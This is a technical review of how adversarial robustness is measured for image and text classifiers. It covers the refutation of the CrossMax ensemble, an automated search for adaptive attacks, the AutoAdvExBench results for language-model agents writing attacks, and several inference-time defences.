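The plain average picks the ship. CrossMax first subtracts each row's maximum, which gives (0, −3, −4), (0, −1, −3) and (−20, −19, 0). It then subtracts each column's maximum, which here changes only the dog column, to −2, 0 and −18. Finally it takes the median of each column. The results are 0 for cat, −2 for dog and −3 for ship, so the cat wins. (For layers of one network, the real defence takes the third-highest value instead of the median.)

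The strongest version without adversarial training combined three such networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that it reached a robust accuracy of 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers at 8/255. The leaders on RobustBench scored 73.71% and 42.67%. Adding light adversarial training raised the ensemble's accuracy to 78.13% and 51.28%, apparently higher than every other published defence.

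The results are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 images, so 78.13% means 100 images correct, with a standard error of 3.7 points, nearly as large as the 4.4-point lead. The CIFAR-100 test used 512 images, and the same table shows only 37.32% accuracy after AutoAttack's two gradient attacks, below the leader's figure. The published 48.16% seems to come from classifying the finished attack images again with fresh noise. This is a reasonable way to score a randomised classifier, but the 11-point gap suggests that many of the attack's successes depended on the particular noise drawn, and that a better attack could produce images that still fool the classifier when the noise changes.

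Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that when they altered a picture until the network assigned it to another class, the changes looked like that class to a person. Robust networks often have such interpretable gradients, so this seemed to be further evidence that the network was robust.

### The reply, and its correction

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, trained the defence from its released code and got 61.8% and 47.9% under AutoAttack, in line with the figures published with it. To check whether AutoAttack could be trusted here, they used a test by Zimmermann and colleagues that retrains a classifier's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial version nearby. The original attack found only 60% of these adversarial versions. They also plotted the loss around an image and saw tall spikes, many of which disappeared when they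 fixed the defence's random noise.

The main step was to attack an easier copy of the defence, with a plain average in place of CrossMax. CrossMax's median passes on only one layer's value for each class, and that layer can change from step to step. An average lets every layer contribute to the gradient. Images built on the copy lowered the original's robust accuracy by more than a third, whereas they would have failed if CrossMax had made the network truly robust.

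| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on the copy with a plain average | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, averaging gradients over the noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Best attack in the corrected paper | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Some images fooled the copy but not the real defence. Zhang and colleagues ran a few more PGD steps on these images against the full defence, and repeated this stage several times. CrossMax's poor gradients mattered less by then because the images were already close to being misclassified.

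The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper reported incorrect final figures of 3.5% and 0.3%. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to how the attack was repeated. Each round limited its changes to 8/255, but measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. The total change was about 16 levels after two rounds and 24 after three, and could reach 160 after twenty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and published corrected results under a new title. The middle rows of the table come from the first version, but they are from single runs, so the error should not affect them.

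On CIFAR-100, the correction moved the defence from 5 points ahead of the RobustBench leader to 29 points behind. Its corrected robust accuracy of 13.6% is well above the 0% of an ordinary network, so some real robustness may remain, although a better attack could lower the figure further. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack had overestimated the defence's robust accuracy by at least 51 points.

Fort maintains that the defence is more robust than this. He attacked a stronger version, which uses all 54 layers, and reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. That is less than half of the 48.16% originally claimed. This version would also score below the leader unless the final figure were twice as high. No outsider has been able to check the adversarially trained version, which had the highest claimed robust accuracy, because the designers had not released the networks or training code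 when Zhang and colleagues wrote.

Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count. In a lecture, he showed an altered image of a house that the network called a road and one of the sea that it called a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience agreed with the network. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels across, so a perturbation of 8/255 may occasionally change what a picture shows. But two chosen examples can't establish how often this happens, and adversarially trained networks keep far more of their accuracy under the same rule.

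### Later tests

Adaptive attacks don't always defeat a defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification to try to erase the attacker's changes. One of them, Hyperprior, masked its gradients and lost its robustness once the attack avoided the masking. Two others, which reconstruct images with realistic detail, lost only a little robustness. Against one of these, PGD with the true gradients was the best attack or close to it, as expected if the gradients are informative. At 16/255, an attack with approximate gradients sometimes did better, so masking may play a part at large budgets. These results are good evidence for the two defences, but other attacks might still succeed.

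Simple ways of cleaning up an image have held up less well. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested them on pictures of web-shop pages shown to an AI agent. Against an attacker who did not know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with random noise. It fell to 8.3% and 12.1% respectively when the attacker used BPDA to get through the compression and averaged over the noise. The samples are small, and the 95% interval for the 8.3% figure is about 2% to 17%, but both drops are much larger than this uncertainty. Defences against model inversion, which reconstructs private training images from a network, show a similar weakness. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), attacks adapted to the defence in simple ways recovered substantially more from the defended networks.

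Gradients can be masked without any of the obvious devices, such as rounding or randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable networks whose only addition was a convolutional front end. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks for reading ballots, one iterative attack with cross-entropy left 16% accuracy at a budget of 255/255. The true figure has to be zero, because that budget lets the attacker replace the image entirely. Reading the code for suspicious components would not have been enough in either case, so it needs to be combined with experiments.

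### Could a program do this?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", mainly because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences. Five of the defences try to detect altered inputs, so the attacker has to design a loss that accounts for both the classifier and the detector. AutoAttack has no such loss, and it cannot recognise a component that looks harmless but only disrupts the gradient. The error-correcting defence, for example, took a logarithm and then undid it with an exponential. This step made the gradients unstable without changing any prediction, so a person writing an attack by hand can remove it.

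This is strong evidence against relying on one fixed attack. It is weaker evidence that no program could choose the attack, because Tramèr and colleagues needed only known techniques, and the same few ideas recur across their cases. Zhang and colleagues describe breaking a defence today as mainly a matter of applying known techniques rigorously, which sounds like work a program could at least partly do. Yao and colleagues' search tool automates some of these choices. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write the attack from a published defence. The task suits automation because success is easy to check by running the defence on the altered images and counting the mistakes. The benchmark's paper described the task as hard but not intractable for the models of early 2025.

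### How far the result depends on the attacker

Attacks written by hand are often criticised because their results depend on who writes them, and two cases support this criticism. The designers of Temporal Dependency, a speech defence among the 13, tried almost exactly the right attack, but it did not always succeed, even with no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues' version of the same idea always succeeded, with a median change only slightly larger than an undefended system required. The corrected paper on the multi-resolution ensemble includes attacks by two teams, which gave different results on the same defence.

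The final figures are also hard to compare across defences. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the 13 under different budgets and norms, with different amounts of effort, and often stopped once they had refuted a defence's claim. EMPIR's final accuracy of 1.5% is therefore no reason to rank it above k-winners-take-all, which ended at 0.16%.

Uneven effort can bias a comparison against the new defence. If an expert spends weeks attacking it while the baseline faces only AutoAttack, the baseline's robust accuracy may be overestimated by more. This matters little for ordinary adversarial training, since stronger attacks have usually lowered AutoAttack's figures by only about a tenth of a point. A deficit of 29 or 40 points is too large for this bias to explain, but a one-point deficit would be reliable only if the baseline had faced a comparable attack.

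The attacker's skill matters much less when the attack succeeds, because anyone can check an adversarial image without knowing how it was made. Fort caught the error in the first reply this way. A failed attack leaves nothing comparable to check, so a high robust accuracy under a hand-written attack is only as convincing as the attempts behind it. This is a reason for designers to publish the failed attacks along with the networks.

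Tramèr and colleagues stress that refuting one defence does not refute its underlying idea. Philippon and Gagné (2023) revisited the error-correcting approach in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*. They explained why earlier versions had been fragile and found that improved ones were more robust to adaptive attacks than ordinary ensembles. Adversarial training designed for the error-correcting ensembles improved robustness further.

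## Automated search for attacks that fit a defence

A program can at least try combinations of the known techniques that Tramèr and colleagues used, although they ruled out automating adaptive attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, by Yao and colleagues, presents such a program, called Adaptive AutoAttack, which is different from Liu and colleagues' attack of almost the same name.

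### What the program can choose from

Yao and colleagues went through existing adaptive attacks and turned their components into a list of options.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Attack | FGSM, PGD, APGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, FAB, Square Attack, NES |
| Settings | For example, 20 to 200 steps of PGD, with a step between a thousandth of the budget and the whole budget |
| Repetition | Random restarts, and averaging gradients over the defence's randomness |
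| Loss | Cross-entropy, margin, difference-of-logits ratio, true class only, or matching another image's logits |
| Form of the loss | Targeted, untargeted or the difference of the two, computed from logits or probabilities |
| Changes to the network | Remove a layer, or replace its backward pass |

NES estimates a gradient from many noisy copies of the image, as Tramèr and colleagues did against k-winners-take-all. Some of the other attacks are old and weak, but Yao and colleagues kept them to avoid assuming which ones would work.

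The program changes the network to give the attacker a copy that is easier to attack. It can remove any layer whose input and output have the same size, which gets rid of components that only disturb the gradient. It can also apply BPDA, where the smooth stand-in for the real component is either the identity function, which passes the gradient through unchanged, or one of two small networks that the program trains to imitate the component. The best stand-in varied by defence. Thermometer encoding, which rewrites each pixel value as a row of zeros and ones, had a robust accuracy of 18.5% when the attacker used the identity, 8.9% with a one-layer network and 3.7% with a two-layer one. For JPEG compression, the identity worked best.

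The program uses the altered copy of the network only to build images, and counts an image as a success only if it also fools the original defence. A badly chosen copy therefore weakens the attack but doesn't produce false successes. The program needs the code that runs the defended network, but no information about how the designers trained it.

### How the search works

The options multiply to far more attacks than anyone could run on 10,000 images, so the program tests most candidates on only a few.

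1. It chooses the copy of the network. With APGD and cross-entropy as a trial attack, it tries BPDA at every place where it could apply, then tries removing each removable layer, and keeps the version on which the attack works best.
2. It tests 64 candidate attacks on 100 images. A statistical model proposes the settings and favours those that resemble the best candidates so far.
3. It keeps the best 16 candidates and tests them on 200 images, then keeps the best four and tests them on 400. The winner becomes the first attack in the sequence.
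4. It sets aside the images that this attack fools, and repeats steps 2 and 3 on the remaining images to find a second attack and then a third.

Step 4 favours later attacks that fool images the earlier ones missed. Suppose one candidate fools 60% of the images, another 58% and another 20%. If the second fools almost the same images as the first, the 20% attack may be the better one to add. Once no candidate fools any of the remaining images, the choice is more or less arbitrary, which explains why single-step FGSM sometimes appears as the third attack in a sequence.

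For each attack in the sequence, the search tests $64\times100+16\times200+4\times400=11{,}200$ attack-image pairs. A sequence of three attacks requires 33,600 such tests, slightly more than running the finished sequence on all 10,000 test images. The search also excludes candidates that exceed a time limit, which is between half a second and three seconds per image for each attack.

Much of the benefit comes from tuning ordinary attacks. On nine defences, Yao and colleagues compared four standard attacks at their default settings with the best version the program found. Tuning lowered robust accuracy by 5.5 points on average and by up to 17.7. The tuned versions of PGD typically took more steps, each a tenth of the budget instead of a fortieth. Settings drawn at random did only 1.3 points worse on average, so how the program proposes its candidates matters less.

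### Results on 24 defences

Yao and colleagues ran AutoAttack and their own program on 24 CIFAR-10 defences, with a budget of 4/255 for nine of them and about 8/255 for the rest. To make the comparison fair, they added BPDA to AutoAttack, whose gradient attacks would otherwise have failed on every defence with a non-differentiable component. The table groups the defences by mechanism. A negative change means robust accuracy was lower under the new program than under AutoAttack.

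| Type of defence | Number | Change in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained networks from the top of RobustBench | 5 | −0.08 to +0.02 |
| Other training methods and network designs | 5 | −0.14 to +0.37 |
| Non-differentiable components | 5 | −10.03 to −0.20 |
| Random changes to the image | 3 | −10.16 to −7.54 |
| k-winners-take-all | 3 | −8.71 to −1.35 |
| Detectors | 3 | −38.10 to −3.13 |

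On the five leading adversarially trained networks, the search found very little that AutoAttack had missed. All the useful attacks it chose for them were variants of APGD. Later studies with A3, MALT and PMA+ also lowered the scores of such networks by only about a tenth of a point. The large drops were on defences that add a mechanism.

Yao and colleagues count ten defences on which their program beat AutoAttack by at least three percentage points. AutoAttack had already reduced eight of the 24 defences, including three of these ten, to below 7% robust accuracy, and a further drop from 6% to 3% would hardly change the assessment of a defence.

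AutoAttack clearly beat the searched attack only on Feature Scatter, one of the defences that lost their lead over TRADES. AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy to 36.74%, compared with 37.11% for the searched attack. AutoAttack also did better on two other networks, but only by one or two images. Successful attacks on Feature Scatter depend heavily on trying each wrong class for many iterations, which AutoAttack does by default. The search had to find this strategy within its time limit, and it produced an attack with two runs of FAB and a targeted APGD run between them.

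The program's attacks often ran faster than AutoAttack, by up to 3.6 times on the leading adversarially trained networks, but these times exclude the search. With the search included, the program took longer than AutoAttack on all 24 defences. On the most robust network, for example, AutoAttack took 818 minutes, while the program spent 761 minutes on the search and another 226 on the attack.

### Gains over a baseline

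Four of the 24 defences are particularly useful for judging gains, because Yao and colleagues made them by adding a component to a network they also tested alone. One base network is AWP. The other is a classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues that learns to model images as well as label them, and has little robustness at 8/255. One added component combines JPEG compression with a reverse sigmoid, a layer that distorts the network's outputs and makes their gradients misleading. The other rotates each image by a random angle.

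| Base network | Addition | Gain under AutoAttack | Gain under searched attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | JPEG and reverse sigmoid | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| Grathwohl and colleagues | JPEG and reverse sigmoid | +10.1 | +0.1 |
| AWP | Random rotation | −10.5 | −18.0 |
| Grathwohl and colleagues | Random rotation | +17.1 | +8.3 |

Under AutoAttack, adding JPEG compression and a reverse sigmoid seemed to triple the robust accuracy of Grathwohl and colleagues' classifier, from 5.15% to 15.27%. The search program removed both components from its copy of the network and built adversarial images on that copy, which lowered the defended classifier's robust accuracy to 5.24%. The base classifier scored 5.16%, so almost all of the apparent gain came from AutoAttack overestimating the robustness of the defended version.

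Random rotation seems to have kept part of its gain on the same classifier. The remaining gain of 8.3 points could still be an overestimate, since attacks on randomised defences improve with more averaging and the program had only three seconds per image. On AWP, the rotation lowered robust accuracy under both attacks, and AutoAttack had underestimated the drop by 7.5 points.

### When the time limit hides the answer

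The program's first search overestimated the robustness of an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network. At 4/255, the attacks it found left 63.56% robust accuracy, close to the 64.91% left by AutoAttack. Yao and colleagues then raised the time limit from one second to 30 seconds per image and searched for a single attack. The search selected NES, which reduced robust accuracy to 17.70%.

NES was among the options in both searches. In the settings Yao and colleagues allowed, it takes 20 to 80 steps and tests 400 to 4,000 noisy copies at each step, so it needs 8,000 to 320,000 evaluations of the network per image. This rarely finishes within a second, and an attack that exceeds its time limit gets the worst score. The successful attack took 38 hours to run on the test set, compared with 2.6 hours for AutoAttack, and the search that found it took another 26 hours.

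The first result showed no sign of a problem. Three separate runs with the short time limit gave similar figures of 62.62%, 62.31% and 63.56%, all at least 44 points too high. Repeating a search shows how much its result depends on chance, but it cannot find an attack that the time limit rules out in every run.

### A defence that can refuse to answer

The largest improvement at the standard time limit was on a defence by Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. Stutz and colleagues train the network to have low confidence on altered images, giving no class a high probability, whereas ordinary adversarial training teaches it the correct labels for them. In use, the network rejects any image for which its highest probability is too low. Stutz and colleagues trained only on L-infinity attacks and hoped that the low confidence would carry over to larger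 changes and other norms.

An attacker now has to make the network give a wrong label and also keep its confidence high enough for the image to be accepted. This requires a different definition of robust accuracy. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the detector accepts image $x$ and 0 if it rejects it, and let $x'_n$ be the altered version of image $x_n$. Yao and colleagues follow Stutz and colleagues and compute

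$$1-\frac{\sum_n\max\{g(x_n)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_n)\neq y_n],\ g(x'_n)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x'_n)\neq y_n]\}}{\sum_n\max\{g(x_n),\,g(x'_n)\}}.$$

The numerator is the number of images for which the detector accepts a misclassified version, either the original or the altered one. The denominator is the number of images for which it accepts at least one of the two versions.

In an invented example with ten images, the detector accepts nine of the originals, and the network mislabels one of these. On three of the other eight, the attack produces a wrong answer that the detector accepts. The detector rejects both versions of the tenth image, so it is excluded from the calculation. Robust accuracy is $1-4/9$, or about 56%. The remaining five images count as robust, although the attack may have fooled the classifier on all of them and been stopped only by the detector.

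This figure is not directly comparable with the robust accuracy of a network that must classify every image. A detector could improve its score by rejecting difficult images, altered or not, so a fair comparison also needs its rejection rate on unaltered images.

AutoAttack left the defence with a robust accuracy of 77.64%, which for an ordinary network would have been higher than any entry on RobustBench in 2026. The attack probably did poorly in part because its losses do not favour confident mistakes. Suppose one altered image gives the true class a probability of 0.01 and each of the nine wrong classes 0.11, while another gives the true class 0.05 and one wrong class 0.90. Cross-entropy depends only on the true class, so it is higher for the first image (4.6 against 3.0). An attack that maximises this loss therefore selects the first image, which the detector will almost certainly reject.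 The difference-of-logits ratio stays the same when all the logits shrink by the same factor, even though smaller logits mean lower confidence.

The search found a better loss for APGD, the probability margin, which PMA later used. It is 0.10 for the first image above and 0.85 for the second, so the attack now ranks the confident mistake higher. Stutz and colleagues had used much the same principle to design an attack on their own defence. The search also selected two versions of Square Attack, which fooled the defence on images that APGD missed. Random search may produce images unlike those the network was trained on, which would make the network's low confidence on them less reliable, but Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

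A sequence of three attacks lowered robust accuracy from 77.64% to 39.54%. Stutz and colleagues' attack had lowered it slightly further, to 36.9%, or to 31.6% in combination with black-box attacks. When Yao and colleagues let the program build a sequence of eight attacks, robust accuracy fell to 26.87%. That is almost 13 points lower than with three attacks, so three were clearly not enough, and eight may not be either.

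None of the attacks in the search space took the detector into account. The program just kept the candidates that produced mistakes the detector accepted. This found a suitable loss without anyone having to explain how the defence worked.

The same selection procedure chose a very different attack against a detector by Hu and colleagues, which catches images that fool the network too confidently. The attack was PGD with a loss that uses only one class at a time. It is relatively weak, and the mistakes it caused were not confident enough to trigger the detector. Robust accuracy fell from 6.25% under AutoAttack to 3.07%. No single loss would have suited both detectors, because an attacker has to make the network confident to get past the other one.

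### Recurrent networks

Other researchers have since used the program on their own defences. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update their hidden activations after each word. The networks classified film reviews as positive or negative and online comments as toxic or harmless. They represented each word as a list of numbers, and the attacker could shift each of these numbers by up to 0.03 for the reviews and 0.05 for the comments.

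RNN-Guard is a form of certified training. For each text, it calculates a region that contains every output that an attack within the budget could cause, and trains the network on the worst point in that region. If the correct class scores highest everywhere in the region, no attack within the budget can succeed on that text. The share of test texts for which this holds is the certified accuracy, which is a lower limit on true robust accuracy.

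The table compares RNN-Guard with PGD training on four pairs of networks, each with 32 hidden neurons. LSTM and GRU are more elaborate recurrent designs. Figures are percentages, and "searched" means the attacks found by Yao and colleagues' program.

| Network and task | Training | PGD | Searched | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, reviews | PGD | 67.00 | 29.54 | 49.82 |
| Plain, reviews | RNN-Guard | 65.68 | 61.37 | 65.29 |
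| LSTM, reviews | PGD | 62.14 | 46.89 | 0.65 |
| LSTM, reviews | RNN-Guard | 67.61 | 56.80 | 65.29 |
| GRU, reviews | PGD | 64.56 | 54.02 | 0.12 |
| GRU, reviews | RNN-Guard | 67.14 | 57.94 | 64.58 |
| Plain, comments | PGD | 82.70 | 26.40 | 38.44 |
| Plain, comments | RNN-Guard | 78.55 | 36.56 | 76.41 |

On the plain network for reviews, RNN-Guard was 1.3 points behind PGD training under PGD and 31.8 points ahead under the searched attacks. Zhang and colleagues use this case, the most favourable of their examples, to argue that testing with PGD had greatly overestimated the robustness of the PGD-trained network. On the GRU, RNN-Guard's lead grew only from 2.6 points to 3.9, because both networks lost about ten points. On toxic comments, RNN-Guard lost 42 points.

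The last column raises a more serious problem. Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under a valid attack with the same budget, because the proof covers every such attack. Yet RNN-Guard's certified accuracy is 4 to 40 points higher than its accuracy under the searched attacks in all four rows, and it is also higher for the other four RNN-Guard networks that Zhang and colleagues attacked this way. Either at least one set of figures must be wrong, or the two tests differed in a way that the paper does not explain.

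The PGD results are consistent with the certificates, so the error more likely comes from the searched attacks, though a certificate may also be faulty. Zhang and colleagues adapted the program to text and ran these tests themselves, and a mistake in the adaptation could have let the attacks exceed the budget. If the certificates and the PGD results are both correct, the true robust accuracy of the plain review network lies between 49.82% and 67.00% with PGD training and between 65.29% and 65.68% with RNN-Guard. RNN-Guard could then be anywhere from 1.7 points behind to 15.9 points ahead, which rules out a lead of 31.8 points. Checking the saved altered texts against the budget would show whether the attacks were valid.

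### Language models as attackers

Yao and colleagues' program can only combine the components on its list, but a language model that writes code could in principle read a defence's code and write any attack. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well such models do this. Its designers, who include several people behind the best-known hand-written attacks, narrowed more than 600,000 preprints down to 211 varied defence papers with public code. They could get the code for only 46 of these papers to run. Most of the rest failed because their code relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. The 46 papers supplied 51 defences, and the designers added 24 from a Google teaching course that reimplements published defences in easily analysed code.

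For each defence, the model receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. A program then measures the defence's accuracy on them. The attack counts as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half its original value.

Models that received only the code and the paper, and could not test their attacks, broke none of the defences. The figures below are for agents, which can run code, read the errors and try again. The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, and the others come from the conference version, published that July.

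| Attacker | Teaching exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 differed by only one defence on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke 30% of the 51 real defences, compared with 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With so few defences, the standard error of Opus 4's rate is about 6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate is also somewhat uncertain, because the March version of the paper gives the count as six of 51 in the text and nine of 51 in a figure.

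Most failures happened before the attack itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to classify images in the required form, and obtained gradients from 22 of them. A single-step attack worked on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. No model in the March tests broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version did not contain. Such failures are little evidence of a defence's robustness, since a defence can survive simply because its code is old.

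Results varied widely by defence. An agent reduced the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network from 85.0% to 2.0%. On Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution ensemble, the best agent lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.7%, whereas Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues had reduced it to 10.9% by hand. Accuracy for Hu and colleagues' detector fell from 49.1% to 36.4%, although the search program had reduced it to about 3%. The benchmark's designers warn that they may have simplified some defences, so these figures are better evidence of the agents' ability than of the defences' robustness.

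Even a perfect attacker would probably not reach a 100% success rate on the research code, because the 51 defences include TRADES, AWP and MART, which all keep more than half of their clean accuracy under the best known attacks. One agent left TRADES with 57% accuracy, which counts as a failure under the benchmark's rule but is within a few points of AutoAttack's result. Conversely, an attack that lowers accuracy from 90% to 44% counts as a success even if a better one would have lowered it to zero. The success rate measures how often agents can expose a weak defence, but not how accurately they measure robust accuracy.

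These results are for models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and are probably a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. The newest model in the project's public table of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table also omits Opus 4, so the absence of newer models is not evidence that nobody has tested them.

### How much of the adaptation a program can do

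A search that chooses a new strategy for each defence avoids Tramèr and colleagues' main objection to automation, which was that no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences. On Stutz and colleagues' detector, the search produced an attack with the same main idea as a hand-written one, but with a longer sequence and a better result.

Two direct comparisons with Tramèr and colleagues' own attacks were less favourable to the program. Against Hu and colleagues' detector, the hand-made attack had reduced robust accuracy to 0% by searching for a suitable point between the original image and an adversarial one. The program's options did not include this technique, and its best substitute left 3.07%. For k-winners-take-all at 8/255, Yao and colleagues removed NES to test whether the program could break the defence without the known solution. It selected three versions of Square Attack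 and reached 2.31%, compared with 0.16% for the hand-made attack. Both defences would count as broken either way, so the missing techniques made little practical difference. Zhang and colleagues are nevertheless wrong to describe the program as more effective than hand-made adaptive attacks in general.

Yao and colleagues expect the program to take over only the trial and error of combining and tuning attacks, while people keep inventing new types. The k-winners-take-all result at 4/255 suggests that people also have to decide how to divide the computing time among attacks. Someone who had read the k-winners-take-all paper would know that the defence makes gradients useless by design, and would give a slow, gradient-free attack the hours it needs. The program lacks this information and treats every slow attack alike. A language model could perhaps make this judgement after reading the paper,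 but giving the agents of early 2025 the defence's paper did not help them and sometimes made their attacks worse.

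## Two inference-time defences from 2025 and 2026

Some defences operate partly at inference time, when the trained network classifies an image. The reported gains for two recent ones are about five and eight points over an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One uses a module to rescale a hidden layer, and the other averages the network's features over slightly shifted copies of the image. Neither has been tested against most of the attacks that revealed weaknesses in earlier defences, and an older group of inference-time defences performed poorly when independent researchers attacked them.

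### Nine test-time defences from 2020 to 2022

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine defences that adapt either the image or the network during classification. A typical one takes several gradient steps to clean the image, then passes it to an ordinary network, called the static model. The defences made classification 2 to 518 times slower. Croce and colleagues compared each defence with its static model, using perturbations of up to 8/255 (2/255 for Chen's). The table names each defence by its mechanism and first designer and gives robust accuracy in per cent.

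| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Static model | Gain over static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that solves a differential equation (Kang) | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | −1.7 |
| Extra perturbation against all classes (Wu) | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | −2.0 |
| Extra perturbation towards the predicted class (Alfarra) | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 0.0 |
| Cleaning guided by a detector (Hwang) | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | −5.5 |
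| Cleaning guided by contrastive features (Mao) | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | −1.0 |
| Correction of hidden activations (Chen) | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | +5.6 |
| Self-supervised cleaning (Shi) | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | +3.7 |
| Cleaning with an auxiliary network (Qian) | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | +4.9 |
| Cleaning with an energy-based model (Yoon) | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | +33.7 |

(Chen's designers had reported about 50%. The 34.5% comes from a replication of their test.)

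The first five static models were already robust, and none gained from its defence. The deficits of one or two points are close to the sampling error, since most of these tests used 1,000 images. The last four defences improved weak networks, but all ended well below ordinary adversarial training.

Some of the original tests were flawed because of a default setting in AutoAttack. When all its attacks fail on an image, AutoAttack returns the image unaltered. This is harmless in a direct test, but if a tester builds the images on a robust static model and then gives them to the defended version, most of them are clean. Kang's defence scored 60.9% on images that AutoAttack had built on the static model. Croce and colleagues then used APGD to raise the static model's loss as far as possible on every image, whether or not the label changed, and the score fell to 52.2%.

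Alfarra's defence changes the image so that the network becomes more confident in the class it already predicts. This almost never changes the label, but it flattens the loss, which makes both PGD and Square Attack less effective. RayS uses only labels, and with 10,000 queries per image it left accuracy at 66.6% both with and without the defence. The defence's designers had also run decision-based attacks, but measured 86.0% accuracy in both cases, barely below the clean accuracy of 88.0%. They had probably used these attacks incorrectly or stopped them too early.

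Attacks on other defences had to go through the whole cleaning process. Croce and colleagues attacked Shi's defence by averaging the gradients at all the partly cleaned images, not only the last one. Yoon and colleagues had replaced the cleaning step with the identity function to get a gradient for their defence, although the real gradient was available. APGD with the real gradient, averaged over 200 random runs, cut accuracy to half the reported figure.

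### Activation Amplification and Attenuation

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* presents a module that is added to a network before adversarial training and stays there afterwards. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues designed the module, which they abbreviate as A3.

In a ResNet-18, the module comes after the last block of layers, whose output has 512 channels. A channel is a small grid of activations that respond to the same feature at different positions. The module works in four steps.

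1. It averages each channel over its positions, and a linear layer turns these averages into one number $z_c$ per channel.
2. It computes a mask value for each channel. The published formula simplifies to
$$m_c=\sigma\!\left(\frac{z_c+g_c}{0.1}\right),$$
where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $g_c$ is random noise. Division by 0.1 pushes most mask values close to 0 or 1.
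3. It adds up the absolute activations in all channels, $s_1$, and those in the masked channels, $s_2$, and computes
$$f=\frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}.$$
4. It multiplies the masked channels by $1-f$ and the others by $f$.

If the activations sum to 1,000, of which 100 are in masked channels, then $f$ is about 0.67. In attenuation mode, which is used at inference, the module multiplies the masked channels by about 0.33 and the others by about 0.67. In amplification mode, it multiplies the masked channels by $1+f$, or about 1.67, and the others by $2-f$, or about 1.33.

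Amplification serves only as a bad example during training. One extra loss penalises the network if the attenuated version does worse on an adversarial image than the amplified version does on the original. Another pulls the attenuated logits for the adversarial image towards those for the original and away from the amplified ones.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The middle column shows results for a network trained with the module but tested with it switched off. An image counts towards the "ensemble" figure only if the network classifies it correctly without an attack and under FGSM, both versions of PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W).

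| Attack | Plain ResNet-18 | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04 | 85.11 | 84.37 |
| FGSM | 56.96 | 57.78 | 62.43 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12 | 51.56 | 58.66 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51 | 48.87 | 57.01 |
| C&W | 48.19 | 51.62 | 52.33 |
| Ensemble | 46.05 | 48.73 | 51.04 |
| AutoAttack | 44.28 | 46.72 | 47.28 |

The module raises robust accuracy by 4.99 points under the ensemble and by 3.00 points under AutoAttack. If AutoAttack is treated as the best possible attack, the gain identity implies that the ensemble overestimates robust accuracy by about two points more for the network with the module than for the plain one.

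Most of the gain under AutoAttack comes from training with the module. A network trained this way scores 46.72% even with the module switched off, 2.44 points above the plain network. Switching it on adds only 0.56 points under AutoAttack, compared with 7.1 under 20-step PGD and 8.1 under 100-step PGD. The 0.56-point gain could be noise, and the published totals aren't enough to tell.

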